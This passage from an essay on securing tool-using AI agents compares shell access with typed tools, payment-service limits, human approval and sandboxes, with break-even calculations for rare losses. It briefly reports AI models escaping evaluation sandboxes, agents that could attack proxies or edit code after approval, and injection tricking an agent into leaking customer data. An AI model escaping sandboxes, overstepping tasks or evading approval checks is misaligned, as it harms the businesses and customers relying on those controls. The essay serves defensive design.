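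Isolation doesn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one. To enforce the $50 limit, some part of the system has to read `amount` in the request as the size of a refund and compare it with the limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes restricting which tools an agent may use from restricting the arguments it may give them, such as a recipient or an amount.

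The payment service can refuse any refund above $50 from the agent's account without inspecting the shell command. However the agent writes that command, the service must receive a request in the format its API accepts, with the order number and amount as separate, labelled values.

The service can also enforce limits that a check on single requests would miss. An agent that can't refund $4,000 at once could send 80 refunds of $50. Each is within the limit, so a simple proxy would pass them all, as would the harness if it checked typed `refund` calls one at a time. The payment service records what the customer paid for order 1042 and how much it has already refunded, so it can reject further refunds when the total is too high.

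Consent can work similarly. The service stores the request, shows an employee the order and the amount, and pays only after the employee agrees, using a login that the agent doesn't have. The employee approves the exact values the service will use. Approving a shell command is less secure, because the agent could change `fix.py` after the employee reads it but before it runs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* lists the delay between approval and execution among the things runtime checks should cover. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is another limit of this kind.

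The shop may not control the payment service, however. If an outside payment company provides one key that can do everything, the shop has to put the rules in its proxy:

```text
GET  /orders/...   allow
POST /refunds      allow if amount <= 50 and an employee has agreed
anything else      refuse
```

This is effectively a catalogue, because somebody has to list the permitted operations, work out what their arguments mean and update the rules when the API changes. The agent can still use its shell freely for files and calculations, but it can do only two things with the shop's orders and payments. With outside limits, the shop still has to define its riskiest actions, but those definitions apply to every program that uses the service, including future agents.

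### Where outside limits leak

A sandbox is software, so it can have faults. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), internal OpenAI models escaped an evaluation sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy, and a misconfigured sandbox let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet. An online shop with less expertise than these companies will probably make similar mistakes.

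The OpenAI case also shows that a proxy meant to protect a system can itself be attacked. An agent with a shell can write and run code to attack the proxy, while an agent that can only call `get_order` and `refund` has much less to attack with. The harness and the services behind those tools may still have faults of their own. This advantage of a narrow interface should matter more as models get better at finding security flaws.

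Network limits control where data goes, but not what it contains. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on coding agents, makes this point about lists of permitted domains. It also notes that GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now all have built-in sandboxes. The shop's agent has to contact the service it uses to answer customers. An attacker could trick it into putting another customer's address in a reply, which would go to a permitted host from a valid account. A typed tool for sending replies would have the same weakness if the agent could read other customers' orders.

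A container also doesn't protect the files inside it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which studies coding agents that overstep their tasks, uses narrow tools to reduce damage to them. One tool can change only the body of a named function, whereas a general editing tool might overwrite the whole file. Container permissions can't distinguish between these edits, because both write to the same file. Developers can usually undo such damage from a project's history, unless the agent can delete that too.

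People disagree about how much human review a sandboxed shell needs. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that rates tools by whether it can undo or limit their effects. Its shell runs in a sandbox with no network access but still gets the riskiest rating, "wild", and every call needs a review by default. Writing a file is only "tame" because the harness can restore the old version. Publishing code is also "tame" because, although the harness can't undo it, the agent may publish only to places listed in the permission. Willison wants a sandbox so that nobody has to review every command. That seems right for a folder the user could throw away, but less so if the folder contains the only copy of something valuable.

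### Programs restricted to a catalogue

Mak and colleagues recommend programmatic tool calling as a compromise for companies that have to restrict their agents to approved actions, but it doesn't match the shell's completion rate. On APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 fully completed 22.3% of the tasks with programmatic tool calling, 24.2% with ordinary typed tools and 30.0% with bash. Programmatic tool calling reduced the cost per task from $0.73 with typed tools to $0.61, but bash cost only $0.48.

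A company that wants this protection has to leave the shell out of the catalogue. Pi's Codemode and Claude Code's experimental Code Mode both include it. InfoQ reports that Anthropic changed how its automatic checks review the calls that Code Mode programs make.

### Weighing extra work against rare losses

A company deciding whether to allow a shell has to compare a small, regular benefit with a large, rare loss. The following calculation is only an illustration. It uses the difference between 24.2% and 30.0% of tasks completed, which is 5.8 percentage points, and supposes that each completed task is worth $20:

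```text
gain per task     = 0.058 × $20       = $1.16
break-even point  = $50,000 ÷ $1.16   ≈ 43,000 tasks
```

One $50,000 loss that wouldn't have happened with typed tools would cancel the benefit of using the shell for about 43,000 tasks.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Additional tasks completed with bash | 5.8 points | Measured by Mak and colleagues on 480 tasks |
| Value of a completed task | $20 | Assumed |
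| Cost of a serious loss | $50,000 | Assumed |
| How often a shell causes such a loss | Unknown | The calculation gives only the break-even rate |

The measured gain from bash is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the two completion rates overlap, running from 20.4% to 28.1% for typed tools and from 26.0% to 34.2% for bash. The gain also varies with the work. On TheAgentCompany, bash raised the same model's completion rate by 26.5 points, which would be worth $5.30 a task and move the break-even point to one loss in about 9,400 tasks. Including the $0.25 that bash saved per task on APEX-Agents would move the break-even point from one loss in 43,000 tasks to one in about 35,000.

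The unknown rate is a much bigger problem, because ordinary tests can't measure anything so rare. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes a number of independent tasks without a loss, a company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by that number. Showing that losses are rarer than one in 43,000 would take about 129,000 tasks without a loss. Even if none of the 2,911 terminal runs in the ServiceNow audit had caused a serious loss, that would only show that the rate is below about one in 970. Attacks add to the problem because they aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again the same day.

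Outside limits can change the calculation by reducing the largest possible loss. If the payment service capped the agent's total refunds at $1,000 a day, and the shop checked the refunds every evening, a bad day would cost at most $1,000 in refunds. The break-even point would then be one such loss in about 860 tasks, and a trial of roughly 2,600 tasks could show whether the agent did better than that. A shell could easily be worth having only with this limit. The same limit would improve a catalogue, since an agent can also lose $50,000 through a typed `refund` tool with no cap.

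### Familiar notation over narrow actions

If shells worked well because models know the notation, developers could keep the benefit without the danger. The shop could let its agent write a command such as this:

```text
refund --order 1042 --amount 40
```

The line looks like a shell command, but no shell needs to run it. The harness can translate it into the same typed action as the JSON call, apply the same checks and reject any command that isn't on its list.

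In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested this idea in three simulated environments, for household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. They defined one set of typed actions for each environment and presented it to six models either as MCP tools or as commands. Both versions used the same validation and allowed the same actions. This comes close to the comparison missing from the studies of purpose-built tools, which would offer the same model the same operation in both forms.

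Neither form was better overall. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with MCP tools on the household tasks, but 59.5% with commands and 64.4% with MCP tools on the shopping tasks. Other models showed similar reversals. The choice of form can therefore make a large difference to a particular model on a particular job. Four of the six models were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the differences may be smaller for the strongest models. A developer can safely try both forms and keep whichever works better, because the choice doesn't affect what the agent can do.

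Breadth can't be separated from risk in the same way, because the limits work by reducing breadth. Most of the shell's measured advantage came from broader access, so each restriction could remove some of that advantage. How much it removes depends on whether the agent was using the blocked access. ServiceNow's terminal agents made nearly all their calls to a single platform, so blocking other hosts would have removed almost none of their advantage. Restricting their accounts to a few operations would have removed much more, and would have recreated many of the gaps that made the MCP tools perform so badly.

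There is some evidence that a confined shell keeps part of its advantage. On APEX-Agents, the "bash" that Mak and colleagues tested was already a restricted shell for working on a shared folder of files, and it still beat the typed tools. An agent that analyses spreadsheets is easy to limit from outside because it mostly needs to read files and run calculations, and it can do both inside a container. The shop's agent is also easy to limit, because its important actions are refunds, which need narrow rules whatever the interface, and it has little use for the rest of a shell. The hardest case is an agent that manages a company's servers and databases, because the access that makes it useful also lets it delete them. A container can't solve that problem, so somebody has to decide which deletions the agent may make, and the service has to enforce that decision.
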